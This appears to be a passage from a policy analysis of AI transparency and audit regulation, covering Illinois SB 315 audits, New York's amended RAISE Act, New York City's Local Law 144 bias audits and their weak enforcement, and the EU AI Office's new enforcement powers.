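Evidence from the first year is also mixed on whether disclosure leads to better rules. The July incident prompted proposals to widen the law, including OpenAI's, but the evidence came from a voluntary announcement rather than a report under SB 53. Illinois has since added audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as a move from transparency to verification. The idea is very unlikely to have come from SB 53's disclosures, because Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, only five months after California's law took effect, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had already pointed to an Illinois audit bill in November 2025.

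Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised New York's original RAISE Act for forbidding the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced the original text with one much closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the new state office can consider further reporting requirements through its own regulations, which partly answers the complaint about updating.

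### What the Illinois audits will examine

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law and any other material reasonably necessary for the work, though the company may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviation from the law's requirements, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls.

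An auditor with these powers could probably have helped resolve the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by reading the internal tests and asking the safety staff what the disputed sentence meant. But the audit concerns compliance with the law, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. The bill also lets the company redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

### Compulsory audits in New York City

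New York City has required outside audits since July 2023, though of much simpler systems. Local Law 144 covers employers that use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates who live in the city that they will use the tool.

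The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the women's ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. American officials have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8, like this one, may indicate discrimination.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's position by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the two documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

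These low numbers don't give a compliance rate, because the law applies only if software plays a big enough part in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may use no tool at all. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers had a tool that the law covered, but 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing document doesn't show whether the employer broke the law. This is arguably worse for a transparency law than a low compliance rate, since neither the public nor the regulator can tell how well the law is working.

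For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the same law. They concluded that the city had not established an effective audit regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, vendors and auditors worked this out themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but they help explain why so few reports appeared.

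The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's helpline, and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the department properly.

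The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they identified at least 17 potential cases. They could only call these cases potential because, like the students, they were unsure which tools the law covered. But the department and the auditors reviewed the same companies, so a difference this large suggests that the department's checks were superficial. It also means that a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because rejected candidates who have never seen a notice do not know that there is anything to complain about.

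Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its law uses computing power and revenue thresholds to determine which developers it covers, so a company has much less room to declare itself exempt. The state will also publish a list of registered large developers, which would make a missing audit report from any of them easy to spot. However, a developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would fall outside the law.

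### Regulators who can ask for the records

The European Commission can enforce the EU's rules directly, without relying only on complaints or hired auditors. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million.

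Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies must now expect that someone may read their technical files. The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, from companies that build on the models, and from whistleblowers. No fine under the new powers seems to have been made public by early December 2026, which is unsurprising after four months. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

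In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the AI Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. Regnier's first claim was too broad, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. National authorities, which will enforce most of those rules, are behind schedule. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

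Strong powers also don't guarantee that a regulator hears of problems early. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU learned of the July incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### Publishing a document and changing conduct

Full compliance with a disclosure law would show only that companies had published the required documents. To measure the law's effect on conduct, researchers would need to know what companies would have done without it. The New York legislature acknowledged in the RAISE Act that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 changed the company's conduct, though the company now risks a penalty if it doesn't follow the framework.

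That penalty could make a company take more care to do what it has promised, as supporters of certificates expect. It could also lead the company's lawyers to make the next framework vaguer, which would reduce both the risk of a violation and the value of the document. After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended its reading of the framework and did not announce new safeguards. That may have been reasonable if the safeguards were unnecessary, so the case does not show which effect is stronger. Counting the commitments specific enough to violate in the same companies' frameworks before and after January 2026 would be more informative.

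Nearly all the audits published under New York City's Local Law 144 reported impact ratios above 0.8. The law may have led employers to replace biased tools, or the tools may have been fair all along. Another possibility is that employers with bad results decided the law did not cover them and published nothing. Wright and colleagues consider this last explanation plausible, but their data cannot rule out the others. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that scores 0.7, although other anti-discrimination laws might.

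The American state laws have a similar gap. An Illinois auditor must recommend improvements where a developer has departed from the law's requirements, but the bill doesn't oblige the developer to adopt them. In the EU, a disclosure can lead directly to a compulsory change, because the EU can order a provider to reduce a risk. In Illinois, pressure to change will have to come from the Attorney General, customers or the press, who can compare the dated reports. If an auditor finds in 2028 that a company skipped a promised test, anyone can check the 2029 report to see whether the company ran the test that year, unless the company has redacted that information.
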